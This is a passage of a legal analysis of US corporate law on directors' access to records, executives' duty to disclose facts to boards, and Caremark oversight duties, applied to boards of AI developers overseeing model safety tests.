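A board can also form a special committee with the excluded director's knowledge, and that committee can keep its lawyers' advice to itself. Morgans's directors had worked in secret until 30 March, so Laster protected only the legal advice their subcommittee received from that day on. He left open how much a committee must tell the rest of the board and whether it can still withhold its papers after finishing its work.

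A director also loses access to the board's legal advice once he and the company are so clearly at odds that he can no longer reasonably think the board's lawyers are acting for him. Tensions had probably begun to rise when OTK announced its candidates. But the other directors had misled Kalisman until 30 March, and Laster thought it would be unfair to reward them with an earlier cutoff date.

Directors allied with the founder have the same right to see company records as the founder's critics. In *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors' Right to Access Corporation Information*, Giles describes a case in which a director affiliated with a controlling stockholder sought the communications of a special committee and those between unaffiliated directors and the company's lawyers. A board that wants to investigate its founder in confidence would therefore be wise to set up a committee openly,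 with its own lawyers, before the sensitive work starts.

### The test in section 220(d)

Kalisman was already suing over the deal, but a director who only wants records can use section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Under the current text, published by Counsel Stack, "any director" may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably connected with his or her role on the board. The company has to prove that the purpose is improper. The court can decide the claim in a short case limited to the question of access, and can attach any conditions it thinks proper. Shareholders have a weaker right, which Delaware narrowed significantly in 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

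Bonnie David, then a magistrate of the court, applied the test to a dispute over a dental business in *Jose Mellado, D.M.D. v. ACPDO Parent Inc* (David, 2023). She describes how Mellado, a Florida dentist, brought in a private equity firm to expand his practices and later lost his job as chief executive of the management company, but remained a director of its parent. The firm's directors formed a restructuring committee without telling him, and he learned of it from papers sent at 9:48 p.m. the night before a board vote.

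A director in Mellado's position normally has to show only that he is a director, asked for records and was refused. The company must then prove that his purpose was improper. David put the burden on Mellado instead, because he had withheld evidence about his contacts with a state agency that was investigating the business for Medicaid fraud. Mellado still won, because David found that he sincerely wanted the records to do his job as a director, although he also meant to help the agency and, to a lesser degree, his other lawsuits.

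His other motives did limit what he received. Mellado had asked for 13 categories of records. David recommended that he get the minutes, committee papers, financial records and materials from monthly operations meetings. She refused his broad requests for directors' and officers' emails because he had not pointed to specific records and seemed to be searching for evidence to use elsewhere.

### California's absolute right

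Section 6334 of California's Corporations Code, quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California*, gives every director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation "the absolute right at any reasonable time" to inspect and copy all its records and to inspect its physical properties. Directors do not have to give a reason. This looks deliberate, because the state does impose a purpose test on directors of religious corporations, in a provision reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 9513*. If a nonprofit refuses a lawful demand, the county's superior court may enforce the demand, under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 6336*.

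California gives directors of business corporations the same "absolute" right, and *Fowler v. Golden Pacific Bancorp, Inc* (Krause, 2022) held that a court may restrict it only in extreme cases, where inspection would produce an absurd result. A California director can usually avoid arguing about his motives, which a Delaware director may have to defend at trial, as Mellado did.

Companies with ties to both states may dispute which rule applies. In a decision reproduced by FindHOALaw, a California appeals court compared the two rules. When both states have an interest in the case, the court asks which state's interests would suffer more if its law were not applied.

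### What a director may pass on

An investor who puts someone on a board often expects to hear what that person learns. Laster wrote in 2013 that when a director is understood to represent a shareholder, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. He did not have to apply this here, because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material with OTK.

Ten years later Laster applied the principle in Hyde Park v. FairXchange, which involved a private company with three directors, one of them a partner in an investment fund. The dispute followed an unsolicited takeover offer from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Weil's *Representing a Portfolio Company* takes from the ruling that a majority cannot withhold information from a dissenting director without a legally recognised process. Laster also placed two investment funds inside the "circle of confidentiality"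 around the director they had selected, according to JD Supra's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart*. FairXchange therefore could not use privilege to withhold material dating from the director's time on the board. California may be stricter. JD Supra contrasts the ruling with Coley v. Eskaton, a 2020 case about disclosures by a nonprofit director whom a controlling member had elected.

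In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024), a different judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery set a limit on directors sharing confidential board material. Funds run by the investor Carl Icahn had nominated a director of Illumina, a life sciences company. The director, who worked for an Icahn company, gave the funds confidential board material, and they used it to write a complaint against other directors. The judge struck the passages based on that material.

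Under the ruling, a director may share confidential information with an investor that appointed him under a contract or through its own voting power, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Information-Sharing Between Activists and Their Director Nominees* (2024). He may also share it if he controls the investor or owes it fiduciary duties, and so cannot separate the two roles in his mind. Icahn's nominee met neither condition, and he had agreed to a code of conduct that prohibited sharing. The Delaware Supreme Court declined to hear an early appeal in April 2024, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits on Sharing Confidential Information with Activists* reports.

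These rulings give little help to a director who wants to warn a regulator. David treated Mellado's plan to assist the state agency as a reason to limit what he could see. The company also asked her to bar him from using the records in any regulatory investigation without its consent, and she told the two sides to negotiate a confidentiality order.

### Where the right runs out

The court expects directors to identify the specific records they want, but a director who has not heard that a test took place cannot ask for its results. Mellado said of the records he wanted, "I don't know until I see them," and compared himself to a dentist examining a patient whom someone else had neglected.

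The records may also not exist. Section 220(d) lets a director examine what the company has, but not make it run a new test or have an engineer explain an old one. If two executives settle a question by telephone, there may be nothing to inspect. It is less clear whether their emails would count as company records. David noted a 2023 decision that treated informal messages as company records where managers did business informally, but she did not need to decide the point. The current statute's phrase "other corporate records" might cover emails, but the section does not define the phrase.

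Going to court can also end any remaining trust between a director and the executives. Kalisman and Mellado were both in open conflict with their colleagues before they sued. Sascha Mornell, a co-founder and director of the boat-rental company Getmyboat, was too, judging by his lawyers' account in Mornell (2026), *Plaintiff Sascha Mornell's Response to Motion to Consolidate*. He abstained from a merger vote in December 2025 because he had received too little information about the deal. The merger appears to have closed the next day, and the company rejected his later demand for the records.

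Directors who hope to keep working with the chief executive will probably bargain first, and a demand or a newly filed lawsuit can get them some of the records. Getmyboat handed over the formal merger documents a week after Mornell sued. Before Mellado went to court, his company offered him minutes and financial records if he agreed not to use them in litigation without its consent. But even a demand alerts management, which OpenAI's directors were trying to avoid in 2023.

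A director loses this right on leaving the board, even if the company removed him after he asked for records. In *Scott A. Dinsmore v. Tribal Ready, PBC*, a director of a public benefit corporation demanded records on 14 June 2025. Twelve days later, six shareholders with a majority of the shares signed a document replacing the board. Dinsmore sued the following week, and Vice Chancellor David (2026) dismissed his case because only current directors can use section 220(d). Dinsmore can challenge his removal in a separate lawsuit. At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, the founder's signature alone could have the same effect.

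People who oversee a company without being directors do not have this right. A board observer may attend meetings and read papers but cannot vote, and has only the rights given by an agreement. Trustees who elect directors, such as Anthropic's, also depend on the documents that set out their role. If the company withholds something from them, they have to argue from the wording of those documents, and no statute puts the burden of proof on the company.

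### Asking for a model's unedited safety tests

Suppose a director of a Delaware AI developer hears that a model due for release in six weeks gave worrying results in a cyberattack test. She asks for the unedited evaluations, but the chief executive offers a two-page summary.

Her next step is to demand the records in writing. She should say she needs them to decide whether the board ought to intervene before the release, and list them: the results of the named test, the evaluation team's full report, and the written comments of anyone who reviewed it. A request for all communications about safety would resemble the ones David refused.

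The chief executive might reply that every director received the same summary. This reply has some force, because the rule that directors must have equal access does not help the director seeking the full report if no other director has seen it. The chief executive has probably read it and may well be a director too. But David faced a similar problem in Mellado's case, where two directors were also officers, and found no clear line between what they received in each role. The papers she did order came from meetings they had attended as directors. The director would do better to rely on the statute's wider wording and argue that she cannot judge whether a summary is fair without the full report.

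The company could also object that the results are too dangerous to circulate, but a judge can set conditions, such as letting the director read them on the premises without making copies. If it says she will leak them, perhaps because she has criticised the company in public, it will need more than suspicion. It might claim privilege because its lawyers commissioned the tests, but she is normally their client too. The board could openly form a safety committee without her, though Laster's reasoning covers a committee's legal advice much more clearly than an engineer's measurements.

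The company might also say that the records belong to a subsidiary. Section 220's rules for shareholders expressly cover subsidiaries' records, but its rule for directors does not mention them. David still recommended that Mellado receive subsidiaries' financial records and meeting papers.

A judge would ask whether she was still a director, whether the company had refused her demand, whether it had proved that her purpose was improper, and whether she had named specific records she needed for her job. On these facts, she would probably get the report and the test results, under strict confidentiality terms, but she would be less likely to get the engineers' emails.

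Time is the bigger problem, because the model would probably be on sale before the director won. The court told the parties in Mornell's case to plan for a decision within 60 days, and his lawyers described 90 days as typical. Mellado waited four months from his demand to David's report, and the company could still object to it.

Kalisman got his ruling 16 days after he sued. Mellado, in a separate lawsuit over a share issue, took 16 days to win a two-week pause so that he could get more information. Both men were challenging deals their boards had approved. If the chief executive can release the model without a board vote, the director has no board decision to challenge. Her quickest route is to persuade her colleagues, because a majority of the board could order the chief executive to hand over the full report that day.

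## Mindbody and Fort Myers v. Haley: when a chief executive keeps facts from the board

A director can demand records only if she suspects that something is missing, but officers have a duty to inform the company whether or not anyone suspects anything. They act as the company's agents, and under the general American law of agency an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal (here, the company) would want to know, unless a stronger duty to someone else requires secrecy. An officer who answers every question truthfully can still breach this duty by staying silent about something the directors did not know to ask about.

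Whether a chief executive owes damages for keeping facts from the board depends partly on his reasons. Delaware companies can adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Since 2022 they have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but only for claims that shareholders bring in their own name, not for claims that belong to the company. No clause can free a director or officer from paying damages for disloyalty.

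### A pay proposal during merger talks

City of Fort Myers v. Haley (2020) is Delaware's leading decision on what a chief executive must tell fellow directors. It arose from the $18 billion merger of two consulting and insurance-broking companies, Towers Watson and Willis. John Haley, the chief executive and chairman of Towers, led the negotiations. Towers was performing better and worth more on the stock market, but the agreement gave Willis's shareholders 50.1% of the combined company. Towers's share price fell when the companies announced the deal, and firms that advise shareholders on how to vote recommended rejecting it.

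Around this time ValueAct, an investment firm that held Willis stock, presented Haley with a pay plan for the merged company. It could have raised his pay fivefold, according to Justia's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*. Haley did not tell the Towers board about the plan. He went back to Willis and negotiated a larger special dividend for Towers's shareholders, who then approved the merger. Haley became chief executive of the combined company, with a chance to earn long-term equity similar to what ValueAct had proposed.

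A negotiator who expects a huge pay rise if the deal goes through has a reason to ask for just enough to win the vote, so the larger dividend does not necessarily show that Haley bargained hard for his own side. The law firm Morris James describes a claim of this kind as an allegation that the lead negotiator did as little as possible to improve the price, combined with proof that the pay mattered to him and that he hid it from the board. If the directors had known about the plan, they could have sent someone else to renegotiate or supervised Haley more closely.

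The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit because it thought a reasonable director would not have regarded the pay proposal as significant. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to one. Under the test it applied, shareholders who want to overcome the courts' usual deference on this ground must show that:

- the executive had a personal interest in the deal that was material to him
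- he did not disclose it to the board
- a reasonable director would have regarded it as a significant fact when evaluating the deal.

A fact is material to a board if it is relevant and would be important to directors trying to make a careful decision. Shareholders do not have to prove that the directors would have voted differently.

The Supreme Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and made no finding on whether Haley had done wrong. The law firm Morris James notes that such cases are uncommon and that courts have given much less guidance on what is material to fellow directors than on what is material to shareholders. Another firm, Pillsbury, advises boards to ask negotiators about their conflicts instead of relying on them to volunteer the information. The duty to disclose exists even if no one asks, but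 a direct question makes it much harder for an executive to say later that he thought the matter was unimportant.

### A founder looking for a "good home"

Richard Stollmeyer founded Mindbody, which makes software for yoga studios, gyms and spas. In 2019 the private equity firm Vista bought it for $36.50 a share, about $1.9 billion. After a trial, Chancellor McCormick, the senior judge of the Court of Chancery, found in *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation* (2023) that Stollmeyer had tilted the sale in Vista's favour for personal reasons while his directors knew little of what he was doing.

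Stollmeyer had about 98% of his wealth in Mindbody stock and could sell only a little at a time, which he compared to "sucking through a very small straw". He also faced a deadline of October 2021, when his supervoting stock would convert to ordinary shares and his share of the votes would fall from 19.8% to less than 4%. He did not tell any director that he needed cash.

In August 2018 a banker put Mindbody's chief executive, Rick Stollmeyer, in touch with Vista. On 4 September he told two Vista executives that he was getting tired and wanted to find a "good home" for his company. At a board dinner the next evening, he told the directors that he had met Vista but did not give a full account. They told him to keep them informed and not to get "too far advanced" in his conversations. In October he went to a Vista conference for chief executives, where he heard in a presentation that executives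 at Vista's companies had earned $488.6 million since 2017. He described the presentations to a colleague as "mind blowing" and told Vista, without the board's permission, that he intended to explore a sale.

Vista called on 15 October to say it wanted to buy Mindbody. Stollmeyer told his senior managers two days later and asked them not to discuss it with the directors. On 18 October he told one director, Eric Liaw, whose venture capital firm was Mindbody's largest shareholder and also wanted to sell. He began telling the others on 23 October, in separate conversations that let him control the message. By then Vista had decided to commission a market study, which eventually cost $960,000, so that it could make a firm offer before its rivals were ready.

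The board then set up a committee, which adopted written rules requiring managers to get permission before contacting possible buyers. On 10 November Stollmeyer broke those rules by calling Vista to say a formal sale process was about to start. The banker who had introduced him to Vista, and whom the committee later hired, had already told Vista that Stollmeyer wanted $40 a share. In December, three days after bidders gained access to the company's confidential data, Vista offered $35 a share and gave the board 24 hours to accept. It later raised its offer to $36.50. The only other bidder still involved said it needed two more weeks.

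McCormick also criticised the board for failing to oversee Stollmeyer adequately. Only one of its members had sold a public company, and its own lawyers called it "super green". Liaw became the committee's chairman without a vote or discussion, and the other directors did not know that his firm wanted to sell. McCormick wrote that "directors can manage conflicts if they are aware of them", but Stollmeyer had deprived the board of the facts it needed, so he could not use its approval as a defence.

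At trial Stollmeyer denied talking about a "good home". McCormick did not believe him, because a Vista executive had written the phrase down at the time. A director's right to inspect records would not have produced that note, because it belonged to Vista. It became evidence only because Luxor, an investment firm with about 14% of Mindbody's shares when the talks began, sued and both sides had to hand over their documents. McCormick ruled more than four years after the meeting.

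### One dollar a share

When a board sells a company for cash, Delaware courts require the defendants to prove that they made a reasonable effort to get the best price, rather than simply deferring to the board. This standard is named after the 1986 Revlon case. Stollmeyer failed to prove this, but it was harder to determine how much his conduct had cost the shareholders.

Luxor argued that Vista would have paid $40 in a fair contest, making the damages $3.50 a share. Vista's investment committee had authorised bids of up to $40, but the rival bidder, which was using the same private equity model, had seen "no path to $40". McCormick found the best evidence in a pool in which Vista's employees bet on the final price. The line was $37.50, and two of the best-informed members of the deal team thought the price would end up there. She therefore set the damages at $1 a share.

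Luxor also won a separate claim that the documents Mindbody sent shareholders before the vote made Stollmeyer's contacts with Vista look casual. Luxor had not tried to prove that shareholders relied on the omissions or lost money because of them, so McCormick could award only nominal damages. These are usually a token sum, but she again chose $1 a share, following a 1985 decision in which the buyer would still have made a profit at a price $1 higher. She held Vista jointly liable for this second award because its contract required it to correct misleading statements in the documents. Shareholders could collect only one of the two $1 awards.

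On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld both findings against Stollmeyer and the award of $1 a share for tilting the sale, in an opinion by Valihura (2024), *In re Mindbody, Inc., Stockholder Litigation*. For a company of Mindbody's size, $1 a share comes to tens of millions of dollars. The court reversed the finding against Vista because the firm had not knowingly participated in Stollmeyer's breach (Linklaters, 2025), so it did not need to review the second award. *Court Finds Mindbody CEO Liable Under Revlon* (Bookout and Carper, 2023) describes the trial ruling as a rare case of a court ordering an officer to pay damages personally for mishandling a sale.

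### Fraud on the board

McCormick could have decided the case on another theory, "fraud on the board". The phrase goes back to Mills v. Macmillan, a 1989 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the auction of a publishing company. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, wanted the investment firm KKR to win and secretly told it what its rival, Robert Maxwell, had bid. When the board met to choose a buyer, an adviser assured the directors that the auction had been fair. Evans did not mention the tip. The court held that he had a duty to speak and that his silence was a fraud on the board. It blocked an option the directors had given KKR to buy several of Macmillan's businesses.

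The theory treats the directors as victims of the deception, even though they approved the deal. McCormick described two ways courts have used it. In the first, the deception triggers Delaware's strictest review, and the defendants must show that both the process and the price were fair. Misled directors who cannot show this have probably been careless at worst, and their company's charter will usually protect them from paying damages. In the second, the plaintiff proves ordinary fraud, with the board as the party deceived, and outsiders such as banks can also be liable. McCormick saw merit in the second version but called the theory a developing area of law. She did not apply it because Stollmeyer had already lost under the standard he had asked for. She cited a 2020 article on the subject by Joel Friedlander, one of Luxor's lawyers in the case.

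### Who can do what about a concealed fact

A board that discovers its chief executive has withheld facts from it has more options than the company's shareholders do, and it can use most of them without going to court.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A majority of the board | No proof of wrongdoing, though the executive's contract may entitle him to severance pay |
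| Recovery or loss of pay | The board, or a court in a lawsuit by or for the company | A contract term or company policy, or proof of disloyalty |
| Damages | The company for its losses, shareholders for theirs | A breach of duty and usually a provable loss |
| Blocking or undoing a transaction | The company or its shareholders, through a court | A serious breach, and usually a lawsuit before the deal closes |
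| Loss of the courts' usual deference | Anyone entitled to challenge the decision in court | Proof that an executive hid a material interest from the board |

Dismissing the chief executive is the quickest response, but a founder with a majority of the votes can replace the directors who attempt it. Pay is easier to withhold than to recover, so a board would do well to write the consequences of misleading the board into the chief executive's contract. American stock exchanges require listed companies to take back bonuses based on financial results that they later have to correct, but that rule would not apply to a misleading report about an AI model's safety.

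Claims for the company's own losses belong to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue them. If the board will not, a shareholder can try to bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers. Any money recovered goes to the company. The Mindbody shareholders did not have to bring a derivative suit because the low sale price had cost them money directly.

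Timing often determines whether a court can stop a deal. In Macmillan, the judges intervened while the auction was still in dispute. Mindbody's sale closed the day after the shareholders voted. By the time McCormick ruled, Vista had owned the company for four years, so damages were the practical remedy.

Losing the courts' deference does not by itself make an executive liable, but it can decide a case. A judge who defers will rarely ask whether a decision was good. In Haley, the undisclosed pay proposal let the shareholders' lawsuit continue when it would otherwise have ended at the first stage.

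### A failed safety test that has harmed nobody

Executives presumably hide things from boards in all sorts of businesses, but most decided cases involve company sales. A sale gives shareholders a price to challenge, which judges can compare with other bids, the buyer's financial models or even bets made by the buyer's employees. In a cash sale, the defendants also have to justify their conduct, and large investors have enough at stake to pay for years of litigation.

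Suppose instead that an AI developer's chief executive tells the board that a new model passed its cyberattack tests, when in fact it failed one. The company releases the model, which sells well, and a year later nobody has used it in an attack. The directors were responsible for deciding whether to delay a product that might have been dangerous, and they lost the chance to do so. But the company has made money and its shares have probably risen, so a shareholder who sued would struggle to identify any loss.

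A judge might still find that the chief executive had breached his duty, since lying to directors is a form of disloyalty. Even then, the damages could be trivial. McCormick could set nominal damages at $1 a share because she had evidence of what Vista would have paid. She distinguished an earlier case in which the Delaware Supreme Court had questioned a $1-a-share award that no evidence supported. Delaware courts can also make a disloyal executive give up what he gained, even if the company lost nothing, but it would be hard to determine how much of his pay resulted from one false test report.

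A court order delaying the release would be more useful, but someone would have to ask for it in time. Outside shareholders would not know about the failed test, the engineers who knew might have no right to sue, and the potential victims of a cyberattack would not yet know they were at risk. If an attack happened, there would be losses to measure, and lawyers would ask whether the officers had reported the warning signs, a duty that the McDonald's case extended to them. Until then, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive or cut his pay is more useful than any claim for damages, provided somebody tells the directors about the test.

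### The accusations against Altman

No court has applied the materiality test to what OpenAI's former directors say Sam Altman kept from them. Their accusations would also be an awkward basis for a lawsuit like Haley or Mindbody, because OpenAI was not being sold and the nonprofit had no shareholders who could sue. The test is still useful for comparing the accusations if we assume that each is true.

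The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch is a borderline case. Materiality depends on what a reasonable director would have thought at the time, not on what happened later. To the directors of an ordinary software company, the launch might have seemed routine. OpenAI's directors had a stronger claim to hear about it because of the nonprofit's mission. If they had given a standing instruction to report every public release, Altman would have known that they wanted the information, and its materiality would be hard to dispute.

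Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund most resembles the facts of Haley. A reasonable director would want to know about it, because some of the companies the fund invested in might do business with OpenAI. But Haley also requires the interest to be material to the executive himself, and Altman's testimony that he received no money would help him on that point.

Altman allegedly told the directors that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved only one. This would be the easiest allegation to call material, because a false assurance would have given the directors a reason not to ask about the two missing reviews. A court would have to decide whether Altman said it and whether he knew it was wrong. Toner discovered the discrepancy herself, which limits the harm but does not make the statement less important.

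Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had evaluated the model would be material if the directors were relying on the safety board to catch problems, because it meant the safeguard had failed. A very small test might matter less. Altman's duty would depend on what he knew, or should have known, about the deployment.

The GPT-4 Turbo accusation is harder to fit into the test, because Altman allegedly made the false statement to Mira Murati, an officer. A reasonable director would want to know if the chief executive had misreported legal advice to avoid a safety review. As an officer, Murati had her own duty to pass on important facts, and the screenshots she gave Sutskever may have partly met that duty.

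The claim that Altman misrepresented Tasha McCauley's opinion of Helen Toner is closer to Macmillan than to Haley. No one has shown that he had money at stake. But a director deciding whether a colleague should leave the board would want to know what the other directors thought, and a false report could change who sat on the board that supervised Altman. If he did it deliberately, he was interfering with the directors' deliberations, as Evans did in 1988. A judge would find it almost impossible to measure the harm in money.

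## Marchand, Boeing and McDonald's: the duty to set up reporting on the main risks

John Haley and Richard Stollmeyer each kept particular facts from their boards. Directors can also be unaware of a danger because nobody arranged for them to hear about it, and Delaware law holds them partly responsible for that. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's main legal and safety risks to them, and they must respond to its warnings. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty after the 1996 case that established it.

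### What the duty requires

In 1963, the Delaware Supreme Court said in Graham v. Allis-Chalmers that directors could trust their subordinates until something made them suspicious. Directors had no duty at the time to run a "corporate system of espionage", so a board that had heard of no problems faced little risk of liability for failing to look for them.

Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors. Reviewing a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to ensure that timely, accurate information reaches senior managers and the board. Laster (2023) later wrote in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that directors could not be "clam-like passive instrumentalities", waiting for whatever management sent them.

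The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in Stone v. Ritter in 2006. Directors breach it if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call "red flags".

In either case, shareholders have to prove bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Even severe carelessness is not enough. The usual charter clause rules out damages for carelessness anyway, so shareholders have to claim disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat deliberate neglect as disloyal.

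Stone shows how much this protects directors. The bank had paid $50 million in fines because its employees failed to comply with an anti-money-laundering law. Its directors still won, because they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports on it. General Motors' directors won in 2015 although people had died in the company's cars. The shareholders argued only that the company's reporting system should have been better.

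Shareholders also have to bring the claim as a derivative suit, so they must first convince a judge that a majority of the directors could not decide impartially whether to sue. They must do this with specific facts, before they can question anyone under oath. Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and for two decades few such claims got past the first stage.

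### Listeria at Blue Bell

In 2015, three people died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose products contained listeria, a dangerous bacterium. A shareholder sued the directors and two executives. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit continue. The court had to assume that the shareholder's account was true, as did the judges in the Boeing and McDonald's cases.

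According to that account, management had years of warnings. Federal inspectors found condensation dripping into the ice cream cartons in 2009 and reported it directly to Paul Kruse, the chief executive. State and federal inspectors found more problems over the next few years. Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

The board's 2014 minutes did not mention any of these tests, but they did record some good news. In April, the vice president of operations told the directors about "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency, and in September he told them that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015, Texas health officials notified the company of listeria in its products. The directors met on 19 February and did not discuss it. Blue Bell began a limited recall on 23 February. The board first discussed the problem on 25 February, and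 then left the response to management. In late March, as the recall grew, the directors passed a resolution supporting the chief executive. In April, Blue Bell recalled all its products. It also closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

The lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside auditors and government inspections, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. It saw the claim as a complaint that the system had worked badly, as in the General Motors case. Strine disagreed. The manuals and inspections showed what managers were doing, but they did not bring food safety to the board's attention. The board had no committee for the subject, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule that managers had to report on it. General briefings were not enough, since managers at any company will mention operations at a board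 meeting. For a company that made little except ice cream, food safety was "essential and mission critical". The directors had apparently made no effort to find out about it, and a judge could infer bad faith from that.

The decision did not require Blue Bell's board to have a good reporting system. If the directors had asked for quarterly food safety reports and received misleading ones, the shareholder would probably have lost.

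Strine's other ruling matters more for companies with a dominant founder. The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919, and the shareholder had to show that directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes could not impartially decide whether to sue Paul Kruse. The lower court counted only seven. The eighth vote belonged to W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief whom Kruse's father had hired as an assistant in 1981. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. He had once voted against Kruse, but Strine held that suing a man is much harder than disagreeing with him about corporate governance. A court may therefore find that a director who owes a career to a founder is not impartial, even if the director has no money at stake.

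Rankin's dissenting vote came after the outbreak. In February 2016, the board voted to remove Kruse as chairman but keep him as chief executive. He threatened to resign as chief executive, and everyone except Rankin and a new investor's representative then voted to make him chairman again. The directors by then knew how badly the reporting had failed, but they still would not risk losing Kruse.

### Boeing's five committees

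Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had not adequately explained the software to pilots or regulators. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) let shareholders pursue an oversight claim that the directors had failed to set up a system for reporting safety risks to the board and had ignored the warning from the first crash.

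Boeing's board was more organised than Blue Bell's. It had five standing committees, and the audit committee received regular reports on risk and compliance. But no committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and the word "safety" never appeared in its records on the 737 MAX, from development to grounding. A former director, John Briggs, had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Many directors were political figures or finance executives.

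Boeing had also had years of trouble with its regulators. They grounded its 787 Dreamliner in 2013 after battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of safety and quality cases, with up to $24 million more if it did not improve. A board that received risk reports could still fail the test, because the reports left out the risk most likely to kill the company's customers.

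After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing's directors relied on the account of Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, who told them the aircraft was safe. The board first held a call about the crash more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The directors could have hired their own engineers or asked whether the aircraft should keep flying. The information they received came from the company's managers, who decided what to send and when.

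The lack of records hurt the directors in court. Shareholders had used their inspection rights to get board papers before suing. As the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) noted, Zurn inferred that if those papers contained no evidence of safety oversight, none existed.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety, to keep the roles of chairman and chief executive separate, and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees who check aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The board had already set up an aerospace safety committee in August 2019. These changes gave directors more expertise and another source of information besides the chief executive, but could not ensure that the factories worked properly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new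 737 MAX in flight.

### McDonald's: officers have to report upward

Caremark, Marchand and Boeing left open whether executives had an oversight duty of their own. McDonald's shareholders raised the question by suing David Fairhurst, who ran its human resources department from 2015 to 2019. They alleged that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself.

In January 2023, Laster held that officers owe the same duty as directors, usually within their own area of responsibility. Officers must try to set up the systems that bring them information, deal with the red flags they find, and report them to senior colleagues or the board. An officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it just because it concerns another department. Like directors, officers are liable only if they act in bad faith.

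At an AI developer, the head of safety testing would therefore have to pass on a serious warning if the job made her an officer. An ordinary engineer would not have the same duty. The head of cybersecurity could not ignore evidence of an illegal release on the grounds that it was someone else's responsibility.

Enforcing the officers' duty is harder. On 1 March 2023, Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors and the claim against Fairhurst. The shareholders had argued that the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue Fairhurst because they faced liability over the same events. Once the directors were cleared, that argument failed. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) noted that the dismissal raised questions about how much weight the January ruling would carry. Later that year, another Delaware judge applied the officers' duty in Segway's case against its former president,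 but dismissed the claim because it concerned ordinary business problems. Boeing's shareholders had met the same obstacle as McDonald's shareholders. Zurn let them sue the directors but not the officers, because they had not shown that the board was incapable of suing its own executives.

The claim against McDonald's directors failed even though they had received a warning. In 2018, workers filed a wave of harassment complaints and went on strike in ten cities. That December, the directors learned that Fairhurst had pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party, and that he had harassed someone else in 2016. Laster called repeated harassment by the head of human resources "the most vibrant of red flags". The board's audit committee still let Fairhurst keep his job, with a final warning and half of his target bonus. The board dismissed him almost a year later, after a further incident.

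But during 2019, the directors worked with management to hire consultants, revise the company's policies, introduce training and give more support to restaurant owners. Laster held that even a grossly negligent response would not have made them liable. The shareholders had to show that the directors had deliberately ignored the problem, but the records showed meetings, memos and decisions.

The same directors also missed evidence in a quick investigation of the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook. In November 2019, they dismissed him over a relationship with an employee but let him keep millions of dollars in pay. An employee reported a second relationship the following July. The board then investigated more thoroughly and found at least three more relationships, with dozens of explicit pictures in Easterbrook's company email account. Much of the evidence had been on the company's computers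 when the directors approved his departure. McDonald's sued him, alleging that he had lied to the original investigators, and in 2021 he agreed to return or give up $105 million.

### Is AI safety "mission critical"?

The best argument for applying Marchand to AI developers is that OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed policies on the catastrophes their models could contribute to, so their directors could hardly testify that they thought the subject was peripheral. Both companies also depend on one kind of product, like Blue Bell. Meta and SpaceX have other large businesses, but so did Boeing, whose commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017.

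The argument is stronger now that California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that create safety duties for the largest AI developers. Strine wrote that a board must monitor the company's "central compliance risks", and until recently a developer could release a dangerous model without obviously breaking any law written for AI. A board that set up no way of learning whether the company was meeting the new duties would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. It could not rely on employees having filed the required documents, because Blue Bell's managers had also dealt with regulators.

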